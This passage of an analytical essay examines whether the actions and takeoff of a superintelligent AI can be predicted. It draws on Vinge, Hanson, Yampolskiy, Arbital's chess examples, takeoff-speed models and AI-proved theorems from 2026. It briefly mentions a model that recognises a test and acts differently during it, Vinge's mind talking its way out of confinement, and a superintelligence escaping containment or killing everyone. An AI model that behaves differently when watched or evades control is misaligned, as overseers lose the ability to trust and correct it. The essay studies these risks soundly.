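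Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, made the same argument about dogs, which people often use in place of goldfish. Dogs aren't good at understanding one another either, in the sense people mean, so their failure to understand us doesn't show that we are too complex for them. He also distinguished understanding from prediction. People might understand a posthuman world when they saw it, though perhaps too slowly to keep up, even if they couldn't have created it.

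Sullivan concedes that a person may understand a superhuman mind only slowly, and this seriously weakens the case for prediction. Suppose the mind thinks a million times faster than a person, as in Vinge's example of the mind that talks its way out of confinement. A person would need about 2,700 years to follow one day of its thoughts. Sullivan's argument would still hold, because the person could understand everything eventually, but that understanding would come too late to forecast what the mind did.

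Sullivan acknowledged another problem, that some ideas may have too many parts for one person to keep in memory. Hanson answered that groups understand things none of their members do, and already run systems too complex for any one person to manage. That is true of an airline or a power grid, which people can divide into parts and assign to different specialists. It's less clear that a group could understand an idea that only makes sense when someone considers all of it at once.

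Carrying out a procedure is also different from understanding it. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese following written rules to turn Chinese questions into sensible Chinese answers. Many philosophers think this person would understand nothing of the conversation. Universality is therefore stronger support for the claim that people could reproduce a superhuman mind's reasoning, given enormous amounts of time, than for the claim that they could understand it. Hanson's point about abstraction is the better reply to the goldfish comparison, because people already build general theories about minds unlike theirs.

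### What Vinge kept

Vinge's intuition still favoured the boundary, but he admitted that several of his reasons rested on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like. He was thinking in particular of distributed computer systems. He attached a short essay, written for a British science fiction convention in 1996, as an example of one "possible flavor of unknowability".

In the essay, Vinge imagines a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them of superhuman power, in which the boundaries between selves keep moving. Large minds form to work on a very hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, when that is more efficient. He took bacteria and companies as his guides. Bacteria of very different types exchange genes, so a losing strain's solutions can survive in the winners. Companies merge, split up and fail, but their knowledge can survive elsewhere,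 and few people die from the competition.

So Vinge forecast his unknowable world by comparing it with things people already knew, much as Finney did with insects. But he had identified a real problem with predicting an agent's behavior from its goals, which is that the agent must last long enough to pursue them. If a mind splits into forty parts overnight and each part merges with something else, its original aims may be little help in predicting what anybody does the next day. Economists have a milder version of this problem with companies, and often find it easier to forecast an industry than a firm.

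Vinge had come to think that a superhuman would more plausibly have an ordinary conscious self and extraordinary intuition, which would make it easier to forecast. He compared it to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as a large collection of simpler agents. Sullivan thought large companies already worked somewhat like this. A chief executive has a human mind but makes decisions that depend on more preparation than one person could do, and no single person fully understands a Boeing 747.

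With such a mind, an outsider could learn what the conscious self wanted by talking to it, but could not predict its hunches. Similarly, investors can be confident that Boeing will keep trying to sell aircraft without knowing the shape of its next wing. The self might also be unable to explain its hunches, as experienced nurses sometimes know that a patient is about to get worse before they can say why. But people are often wrong about their own motives, and if the conscious self were mistaken about what the rest of the mind was doing, even an honest conversation with it would mislead the outsider.

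### The argument that a predictor would have to be as clever

The second argument for the boundary, from LessWrong's entry on the event horizon thesis, is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you are not one. This argument doesn't depend on any comparison with animals.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presented as a proof his argument that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He defined unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He then assumed that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by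 definition smarter than any person, so the assumption must be false.

Yampolskiy assumed that a person could predict a superintelligence's action in every situation and reached a contradiction. This proves that the person must be wrong in at least one situation, but not that they are wrong in most situations or in any particular one. The theorem would still hold if the person predicted 999 of every 1,000 actions correctly. Yampolskiy himself wrote that unpredictability does not make better-than-random statistical analysis impossible.

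A person can predict most of what a much more capable person does. When a chess player captures a queen, the opponent usually recaptures if possible, as any beginner can predict. A club player might guess a large share of a grandmaster's moves this way, but the grandmaster wins because of the few moves the club player would never have considered.

The proof also holds only if the predictor's time and tools are limited. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, states the idea for domains too complicated for perfect play and for predictors without help from machines. A reader objected, correctly in principle, that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In practice, this would take far too long. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second.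 At one position a second without sleep, a person would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations.

A person with a second copy of the program would do much better. Even with no talent for chess, they could run the copy on the same position and read off the move, if the program had no random element and the two computers did the same computation. AI developers do something similar when they test a copy of a model before releasing it, although a model that can recognise a test may act differently during it. Nobody can use this method to forecast a superintelligence decades ahead, because there is no copy to run until somebody has built it.

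Yampolskiy supported his argument with results about computation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no method can determine for every program whether it will do some particular thing, such as print a given word. This applies to predictors of any intelligence, so it gives no reason to expect a boundary just above the human level. It also doesn't rule out answering the question for particular programs. Yampolskiy quoted a more encouraging result by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. Some automata have to be run step by step to learn their exact state, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that reproduced their large-scale behaviour.

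Yampolskiy concluded that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. His proof is not enough to establish that impossibility. A chess program's moves are hard to predict, but all of its legal moves are harmless. To establish safety, an engineer has to show that a system will take no harmful action, and can sometimes do that without knowing which harmless action it will choose. This is difficult with a superintelligence because people may be unable to restrict it to harmless actions, or to recognise every harmful action in advance.

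### Predicting the result and not the moves

Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for our state of mind when we face a more capable agent. According to its article *Vingean uncertainty*, we become less confident about the agent's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If there were no draws, E would be the probability of winning, and the entropy of the result would measure a forecaster's uncertainty about it.

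| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Uncertainty about the winner, without draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

The result of a game gets easier to predict as the gap in skill between the players widens, but the moves don't. Suppose a weak player guesses a much stronger player's moves correctly 60 percent of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is about one in 750 million. If the stronger player improved further, the weak player's guesses would probably get worse.

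Yudkowsky made the same point on LessWrong with Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He could predict a move only by looking for the best one himself, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov was the better player affected only his forecast of how the game would end.

A forecaster can know the result of a chess game without knowing the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities the forecaster would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. The forecaster therefore has the same expectations about each program's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

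Suppose the forecaster sees a strange queen sacrifice and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is brilliant and a 95 percent chance that it is a blunder. Deep Blue will play it only if it is brilliant, so the forecaster thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Deep Blue will play it. RandomBlue will also play it 5 percent of the time, whether or not it is any good. If Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, the forecaster should conclude that the sacrifice is brilliant and that Deep Blue will win sooner. If RandomBlue does it, the forecaster should expect RandomBlue to be easy to beat. If RandomBlue had a 10 percent chance of a serious blunder on each turn, it would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without one.

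The forecaster knows that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win, but cannot express this knowledge as odds on single moves. Yampolskiy suggested as a rule of thumb that an agent surprises us in proportion to the gap in intelligence between it and us. That may be roughly right for actions, but it is wrong for the outcome of a chess game, which becomes more certain as the gap grows.

None of this requires the agent to be very intelligent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if a thermostat is set to 20 °C, people can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Anything that keeps adjusting to reach a target is predictable in this way. Greater intelligence lets an agent reach harder targets despite more obstacles.

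### Where chess misleads

Everybody knows that a chess player wants to win. Yudkowsky said explicitly that he could predict Kasparov's results because he understood Kasparov's goals. A passenger who doesn't know the route to the airport but trusts a friend to drive there also relies on knowing where the friend means to go.

If the forecaster is wrong about the goal, a wider gap in skill makes the forecast worse. In one variant of chess, the aim is to lose all of one's pieces. Somebody who watched a brilliant player of that variant and mistook the game for ordinary chess would be almost certain of the wrong result. Even a small doubt about the goal limits how confident a forecast can be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a player is trying to lose and would succeed as reliably as it would have won. At a gap of 800 points, its chance of winning falls from 99 percent to about 89 percent,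 and no increase in its skill could raise the figure above 90. Confidence that a superintelligence will succeed is therefore of little use without some independent knowledge of its values.

For current AI models, developers' published rules provide part of that knowledge, though some models follow them much more closely than others. Jakkli and colleagues tested only whether a model would follow such rules, which did not require predicting how it would solve a problem that people cannot solve.

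Arbital argues that if we found a huge alien machine, we could infer that somebody clever had built it without knowing its purpose, because we could recognise its metal pipes and superconducting cables as good ways to move fluids and electricity. But people can only recognise solutions to problems they already understand. A tenth-century engineer might have understood the pipes, but would not have understood the cables.

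Chess also has fixed rules. The player can't add a piece to the board or bribe the referee, and the game has only three possible results. Outside chess, an agent may win by a method nobody had thought possible. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's term for the extreme case, strong cognitive uncontainability, in which an agent knows facts we don't and uses them in strategies we wouldn't recognise beforehand as successful. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, though both had the same kind of brain.

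A tenth-century commander who learned that an army from the twentieth century wanted his castle could have predicted that he would lose it, but not that the army would have aircraft or what the country would look like afterwards. Some goals are impossible for even the most intelligent agent, such as turning lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions, so someone who forecasts that a superintelligence will reach its goal also has to judge whether the goal is possible.

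Prediction is easiest in a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best play. Two people who have mastered noughts and crosses will always draw, and a superintelligence could not beat either of them. Large parts of physics may be closed in this sense, but politics and human psychology probably are not. These are areas where people would most like to know what a superintelligence could do.

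### Two proofs from November 2026

Sullivan's distinction between predicting and understanding had little evidence in 2005. AI systems have since solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, so we can now compare what experts expected with what they understood afterwards.

One problem was how quickly two matrices, or grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The ordinary method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had brought it down to about 2.371. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI's models proved that it is 9/4, or 2.25. In October they found methods that come as close to this exponent as one likes, and on 24 November OpenAI published the proof that no method can do better.

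According to the Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are not counted. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million, although the answer has only 100 million entries. The proof is by contradiction. If matrix multiplication were faster, many networks that check a list for repeated items could be compressed into one network too small to do the job.

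Experts failed to predict the answer, and some had not expected that anyone could prove such a result. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the figure of 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2.

Research is a better model than chess of what a superintelligence's success might be like. In chess, knowing that the stronger player will succeed is the same as knowing the result. But somebody who knew that an OpenAI model was trying to find the exponent, and was good enough to do it, could have predicted that it would succeed without having any idea whether the answer was 2 or 2.25.

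Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT then noticed a second breakthrough, which OpenAI had not announced, among the proof's intermediate steps. This step shows that any circuit of logic gates that checks a list of n items for repeats needs at least n(log n)^a gates, where a is some positive number. Researchers had been trying since the early 1970s to show that a problem of this kind needs a number of gates that grows faster than n for general circuits. Williams called the question "almost a black hole for research". Zamir found the text long and hard to follow, and said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the step's significance before publication. By 4 December a separate paper had set out the result.

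The proof was difficult to read, but after some days human experts understood it well enough to recognise a discovery its publishers had not mentioned, which goldfish could not do with anything people have made.

The other problem, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, turned out as Aaronson and Andris Ambainis expected. In 2008 they proposed that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on problems without special structure, with speed measured by how many times the computer must read its input. They reduced this to the claim that if a low-degree polynomial's values vary enough, at least one of its variables must significantly influence them.

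Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved Aaronson and Ambainis's conjecture. David Turturean, who developed the system, gave it the problem and checked its results. It found a complete proof on the third day, then improved it twice. The proof builds on earlier work by human mathematicians, and its main new step is an inequality obtained from a special pairing of binary inputs. Aaronson and Ambainis had therefore predicted the conclusion 18 years in advance but could not produce the steps that lead to it. In the matrix case, most experts had predicted neither the conclusion nor the steps.

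Before announcing the proof, the company showed it to specialists, who worked through it and explained it to others. Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. The system had also written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People can therefore have good reason to trust a result that they did not predict and do not yet fully understand.

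Both cases support Hanson and Sullivan over the goldfish comparison, but mathematics is where one would expect their view to hold best. Anyone with enough patience, or a simple program, can check a proof step by step, taking as long as necessary because the theorem will not change. Matt Pines, who runs Physical Superintelligence, noted that physics is already different because researchers have to test its conclusions by experiment. A superintelligence's plan for an economy or a war would be even harder to judge. There would be no equivalent of Lean to check it, and people would work out why it succeeded or failed only after someone had carried it out.

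## Whether faster change shortens foresight or cuts it off

If people can judge a superintelligence's plans only by watching them unfold, it matters how long that takes. A brief event can still be easy to foresee. Astronomers can predict a total solar eclipse centuries ahead, though it lasts only a few minutes. But forecasters without a theory as good as astronomy's have to learn from the early stages of an event. They have time to revise their forecasts dozens of times when a hurricane takes a week to reach land, but almost no time to revise them during an earthquake.

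### Hard and soft takeoff

In a message of 16 September 1998, included in Finney and colleagues' collection, Vinge sorted the possible futures into three: no singularity (or none that anybody would recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He thought AI research had a high chance of leading to a hard takeoff, while amplifying human intelligence might develop slowly and then become explosive. He saw the gentlest route as "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that people and their machines are merging into one global organism. Vinge recalled that an audience member at his 1982 conference talk thought this version had happened centuries ago.

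The hard takeoff that Vinge described in a 2005 talk would take about four days, so someone who revised a forecast every week might never get to revise it. He compared the warning signs to those before an avalanche or an earthquake, and suggested that the takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment. In his 1998 replies, he had imagined two states that both believed the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good. Each spied on the other with better and better technology, until the race came down to a few hours in which both took enormous risks.

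Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, and in 2005 he recommended amplifying human intelligence as a way to get one. He admitted that this might not slow the transition, but amplified researchers could keep up with events for longer and might retain some control over them. How far ahead people can predict therefore depends partly on how fast they think relative to the pace of change.

Vinge (2007) wrote in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that events after a singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, which makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. If there is no singularity, planning more than fifty years ahead could be very useful. He expected software to be the most likely obstacle to a singularity, and had half-jokingly proposed a law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law, if hardware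 power doubled every two years, software would improve by the same fixed amount every two years.

Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, found that the best chess programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. The programs still passed the best human players. Steady progress can take machines past the human level, but it gives forecasters a trend to extend.

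### More's Surge

Vinge expected a fast transition mainly because machines would run simulations faster than human minds can. Hanson pointed out that even if faster processors do speed up progress, Vinge still had to show by how much.

Max More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. A human-level mind that ran very fast would still have to wait for the results of its experiments. He noted that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet produced anything smarter.

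More also argued that even a sudden superintelligence would change the world gradually. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. So he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If he was right, forecasters would have years to watch and learn, and the banks, companies and governments they already understand would still exist.

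More's argument depends on a superintelligence having to work through other people. He allowed that physical change could come faster if advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived first. Vinge, replying to a similar point from the novelist Gregory Benford, thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on those who stayed behind.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called More's doubt about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence the best objection anybody had raised. He imagined an AI that rewrites its own program. Each gain in intelligence lets it make its code more efficient, which frees computing power for a further gain. The AI gets stuck at what he called a bottleneck if the gains shrink, and takes off if each gain produces another at least as large.

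If each gain an AI makes leads to another r times as large, the total is 1 + r + r² + … times the first gain, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The AI ends up with twice its first gain if r is 0.5, ten times if r is 0.9, and a hundred times if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A forecaster who could measure r only to within ten percent might therefore be unable to say whether the process would level off or keep growing without limit. This is a reason to expect poor foresight even if everybody agrees about how self-improvement works.

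Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would get stuck at the point where it had to understand its own design, then "snap" upwards past the human level. He considered it possible that all humans have roughly similar intelligence because minds in general get stuck at that level. But he argued that people do not use their intelligence to wire their own brains, so the human case is weak evidence about a mind that can. He thought an AI might stay stuck at the human level for ten years at most, and wrote several times that More could be right.

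### A model that ends after four years

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a sudden takeoff is much simpler. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced his essay "Staring Into the Singularity" to the Extropians as an attempt to show how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be. The essay contains a small model of computers that design computers. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes it in *The Singularity*, calls the idea a "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher.

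Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. When AI systems reach the human level and take over the design, their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years. At the end of each doubling, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times its starting value, where t is the number of years since the AI systems took over. This has the same shape as 1/(T − t), the curve Vinge used to explain the word "singularity".

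Suppose a forecaster can predict three doublings ahead. If every doubling took two years, the forecaster could always predict six years ahead. In Yudkowsky's model, doublings get shorter, so this range shrinks as the singularity approaches.

| Years since AI took over | Time left before the end of year 4 | Forecast reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1.75 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 10.5 months |
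| 3.5 | 6 months | 5.25 months |

The forecaster can always see seven-eighths of the way through the time left. The furthest date they can see moves from 3.5 years to 3.75 and then 3.875, but never passes four. Even a much better forecaster, who could see ten doublings ahead, could see at the start only to within a day and a half of the four-year limit. No one in the model ever notices foresight suddenly getting worse, but no one can see past four years.

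Hanson's fog and Vinge's wall can therefore describe the same future. If forecasters at the start lose half of what they know with each doubling they look ahead, their knowledge plotted against the calendar falls in a straight line to zero at the end of year four. If they lose only a tenth with each doubling, they still have about a third of their knowledge when looking ahead to one day before the end, and about a fifth when looking ahead to one hour before. On a chart of the four years, this would look like a cliff, although they lose the same fraction with each doubling.

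Chalmers noted that the laws of physics would not let the doublings go on forever. In July 1998 Leitl had likewise conceded that Hanson's forecasts might turn out to be accurate if people "run into saturation". If growth stops after twenty doublings, computers will be about a million times faster, and this will happen two minutes before the end of year four. Forecasters who lose a tenth of their knowledge with each doubling keep about 12 percent, however much further ahead they look, so there is no longer a date at which their knowledge reaches zero. Forecasters who lose half with each doubling keep only a millionth, which is hardly different from nothing.

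The end date also exists only for people who think at today's speed. *Can Intelligence Explode* (Hutter, 2012) separates an explosion of speed from one of intelligence and compares what superintelligent participants and ordinary human observers might experience. In Yudkowsky's model, a participant who speeds up along with the computers lives through two years of thought during every doubling. Such a mind can always foresee six of its own years and never reaches the last doubling. This fits Moravec's expectation that he would find the curve smooth if he rode it.

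### What the model leaves out

These illustrative calculations assume that forecasters lose a fixed share of their knowledge with every doubling. But Hanson's point that knowledge doesn't belong to particular years applies to computing speed too. The rule that no signal travels faster than light is as useful after forty doublings as after one. Knowledge of how wages respond to a shortage of workers might fail all at once, when machines can do every job, even if computers were getting faster quite slowly. So how far ahead people can see depends only partly on the speed of change, and a forecaster also has to ask which changes would make a particular piece of knowledge useless.

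Hanson also attacked the model's account of growth, though in a message of 18 September 1998 he called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. If the doubling time depends on the thinking done by all of humanity, it should have shortened as humanity grew, but the world's population had tripled since 1930 and doubling times had not shortened to match. If it depends on the thinking done by hardware engineers, their growing numbers should have shortened it, and this had not happened either. Hanson doubted that doubling the number of engineers in the following year would halve the doubling time.

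Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was not plausible as a scenario. He saw no justification for assuming that the doubling time would stay the same or that AI systems would have exactly human abilities. But he thought actual progress would be faster, since he had left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and thinking that is better rather than faster. He added that once intelligence and technology can improve each other, a forecaster is no longer dealing with "the *human* progress curve". He later marked the essay as obsolete, and Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends.

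Hanson's evidence does not fully answer the argument, because hiring more engineers is different from speeding up existing ones. Two people often duplicate each other's work, and one may have to wait for the other to finish. An engineer who thinks twice as fast has neither problem. Damien Sullivan made a better objection. He wrote that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that the result had been exponential growth. He saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

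Ten years later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He asked what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had to use the computers of 1998, or could use those of 2018. He expected the doubling time to change only slightly, from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen or nineteen, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. Like Hanson's examples of better tools, this example leaves open what would happen if the computers did the engineers' thinking.

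More's point about waiting can be added to the model. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, six months of which go on building factories and testing chips. Faster thinking can't shorten those six months, but it halves the remaining time with each doubling. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, approaching six months, so infinitely many can no longer happen in a finite time. A forecaster who can see three doublings ahead can at first see a little over four years ahead, and this shrinks towards eighteen months. In this model, even a small delay that nobody can remove means that faster change shortens foresight rather than cutting it off.

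Hanson's own growth model, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), also had no point at which prediction stops. In the model, growth depends on how much people invest. People's preference for spending now rather than later limits investment in the familiar slow mode, but in a fast mode returns would be so high that only the world's total wealth would limit it. Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a switch in about a century and a half, and that a new technology could bring the switch forward only by greatly raising the return on investment.

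A slower change can still be hard to foresee. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), Brad Templeton argued that history would stay continuous and compared the change to a "blind corner", a sharp turn that you can't see around until you get there. His example was language, which took a long time to develop and which no creature without it could have appreciated beforehand. A reader, Brian Atkins, objected that after a hard takeoff people would be able to look back and name the few dozen hours in which everything changed. Templeton and Atkins could both be right, because a change can be hard to foresee at any speed, though a faster one leaves people less time to react.

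### Whether foresight grows too

The argument so far assumes that forecasters stay the same while the world speeds up. Lorrey expected people's foresight to improve along with their intelligence, and Chislenko expected large research organisations to forecast better than individuals. Both were guessing in 1998, but researchers can now measure how well AI systems forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which people and AI models answer the same questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments,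 and 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The models already did better than the general public. If the trend continued, they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, although the institute's range ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so the gap between them and the best human forecasters has probably narrowed or closed. But the questions used to compare them resolved within a year or so, in a world still run by people. A model that beats the best forecasters on next spring's elections might do no better than they would on the decade after a takeoff, because neither has examples of such a decade to learn from.

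Better forecasters also don't necessarily see much further ahead. Weather forecasters gained roughly one day of useful range per decade over the past forty years, while their computers became many thousands of times faster. Small errors in a weather forecast grow by the same factor every few days, so halving the initial error adds only a fixed amount of time. If forecasts of society behave the same way, AI might make them much more accurate but extend their range only a little.

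Whether that is enough depends on what limits the pace of change. Suppose each doubling of computing speed lets forecasters see one doubling further. In Yudkowsky's original model this does not help, because the extra doublings all happen before the end of year four. In the version with a six-month delay, each new doubling adds at least six months to the forecasters' reach, so after a while their reach starts to grow and Lorrey's horizon recedes.

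The forecasters in both versions only watch events. Real people and companies that own good AI forecasters will act on what they learn, and others will respond. Share prices did not become easy to predict when traders got computers, because traders who saw that a price was about to rise bought the shares at once. Better AI forecasters may therefore help most with things that predictions don't change, such as the weather or the limits of a material, and less with contests between rivals who all have them.

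### How long a takeoff might last

Recent writers have tried to replace Yudkowsky's single figure of four years with probabilities for a range of durations. In the 2023 essay *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson defined takeoff time as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. If human-level AI arrives by 2100, he gave a 10 percent chance that takeoff would take less than three months, 25 percent less than a year, 50 percent less than three years and 80 percent less than ten years. He described these numbers as still very much in flux.

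In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden looked at a narrower case, in which AI systems take over all AI research and improve only the software. They guessed there was about a 60 percent chance that more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years' worth would. In the more likely case, a forecaster who could normally see three years ahead would see less than a year ahead.

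*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) describes a much slower path, on which progress waits for hardware. Robots and human-level AI systems build their own industry, which becomes able to supply as much computing power as human industry between 2034 and 2039. If that capacity then doubles every year, it grows a thousandfold by 2044 to 2050. Researchers could then train new models so quickly that discoveries which would otherwise take centuries would arrive within months. On this account, superintelligence probably becomes feasible between 2040 and 2045, and by 2050 at the latest. The delay is similar to the one More described, but it comes from the time needed to build factories rather than from institutions.

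These estimates run from under three months to about two decades. They also measure different things, which affects what a forecaster should watch. On one common definition, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which would be hard to miss. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays at around 5 percent a year until a superintelligence kills everybody within seconds, so people watching the economy would get no warning. Davidson's measure counts the tasks that AI could readily do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Someone who tracked it might see a takeoff coming while economic growth still looked ordinary.

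## How forecasts about AI have held up

Nobody can check a takeoff estimate until a takeoff happens. But since the 1950s people have predicted when machine intelligence would arrive, and many of those dates have passed. Their record gives some idea of how far ahead forecasters could predict accurately and which kinds of claim went wrong.

### Vinge's window

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He chose fixed years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast without a fixed date can be postponed indefinitely.

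Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI research, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, another would discover and prove an important new theorem, and critics would find aesthetic value in music written by computers, according to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*. Deep Blue did beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but in 1997, forty years after the forecast. I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century also failed. But he had only called it more probable than not, and someone who makes many forecasts at 55 percent confidence should expect nearly half of them to be wrong.

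Armstrong and Sotala collected AI forecasts and found that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those in earlier forecasts that had already failed. Forecasters most often put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The middle of Vinge's window was about 24 years ahead when he wrote, so his date was fairly ordinary for the field.

Vinge based his forecast window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that if the forecast was failing, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated machines. Something like this partly happened. Around 2005 the clock speed of individual processors stopped rising much, but manufacturers used more processors in parallel, and total computing power kept growing.

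In 2003, in notes to a later edition of the essay, Vinge still called the range reasonable, though he now thought software complexity was the strongest argument against it. He suggested watching progress with large software projects and the use of ideas from biology in massively parallel systems. The second was a good choice, because today's AI models are neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain and run on huge numbers of processors at once.

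Vinge was less accurate about the route to superhuman intelligence. He thought amplifying human intelligence, through closer links between people and computers, was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. The most capable systems of 2026 are AI models, and nobody has amplified a person's mind to a comparable degree.

Nobody can grade the forecast window until the end of 2030. Even then, graders may disagree, because AI systems already beat specialists in parts of mathematics but still fail some puzzles that ordinary people can solve.

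### Seven Extropians in 1995

In the feature "Future Forecasts", in issue 15 of their magazine, the Extropians predicted when advances they hoped for would arrive. According to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*, the forecasters were Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Eric Drexler, FM-2030, Mark Miller, Max More and Nick Szabo. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, looked back at their answers 28 years later. The questions included when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when there would be machines that eat asteroids and reproduce.

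Neither exists yet, so any of the seven who picked a year before 2026 was wrong, while anyone who picked a later year may still be right. Asking for a single best date gives the same credit to a forecaster who was nearly certain and one who was guessing, and it favours people who choose distant years.

One of the seven, the Iranian-American futurist FM-2030, had built a date into his name. He died in 2000, and SCENARIO Magazine's *The Zombie Futurist* (2020) describes his body as preserved in liquid nitrogen in Arizona. He is due to be revived in 2030, the year he would turn 100, but nobody knows how to do it.

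The same issue of the magazine had several articles on digital money, which the circle predicted much better. Tabarrok notes that the three most likely candidates for the inventor of Bitcoin, which began running in 2009, were all Extropians: Szabo, Hal Finney and Wei Dai. Digital money needed only clever software, and some of the people who expected it were also working on it, so their forecast was partly a plan and easier to get right. Longer lives and asteroid-eating machines needed decades of progress in medicine and engineering that no small group could supply.

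Hanson complained in 1999 that sceptics about futurism dwelt on how far off past predictions were, although most of the people the media asked for predictions were not decent futurists. That defence doesn't help much with the 1995 forecasts. Drexler had done more than anybody to work out what molecular machines might do, and Bridge worked in cryonics. Both knew the technologies well, but knowing what a technology might eventually do is different from knowing how long it will take to build.

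### Kurzweil's 86 percent

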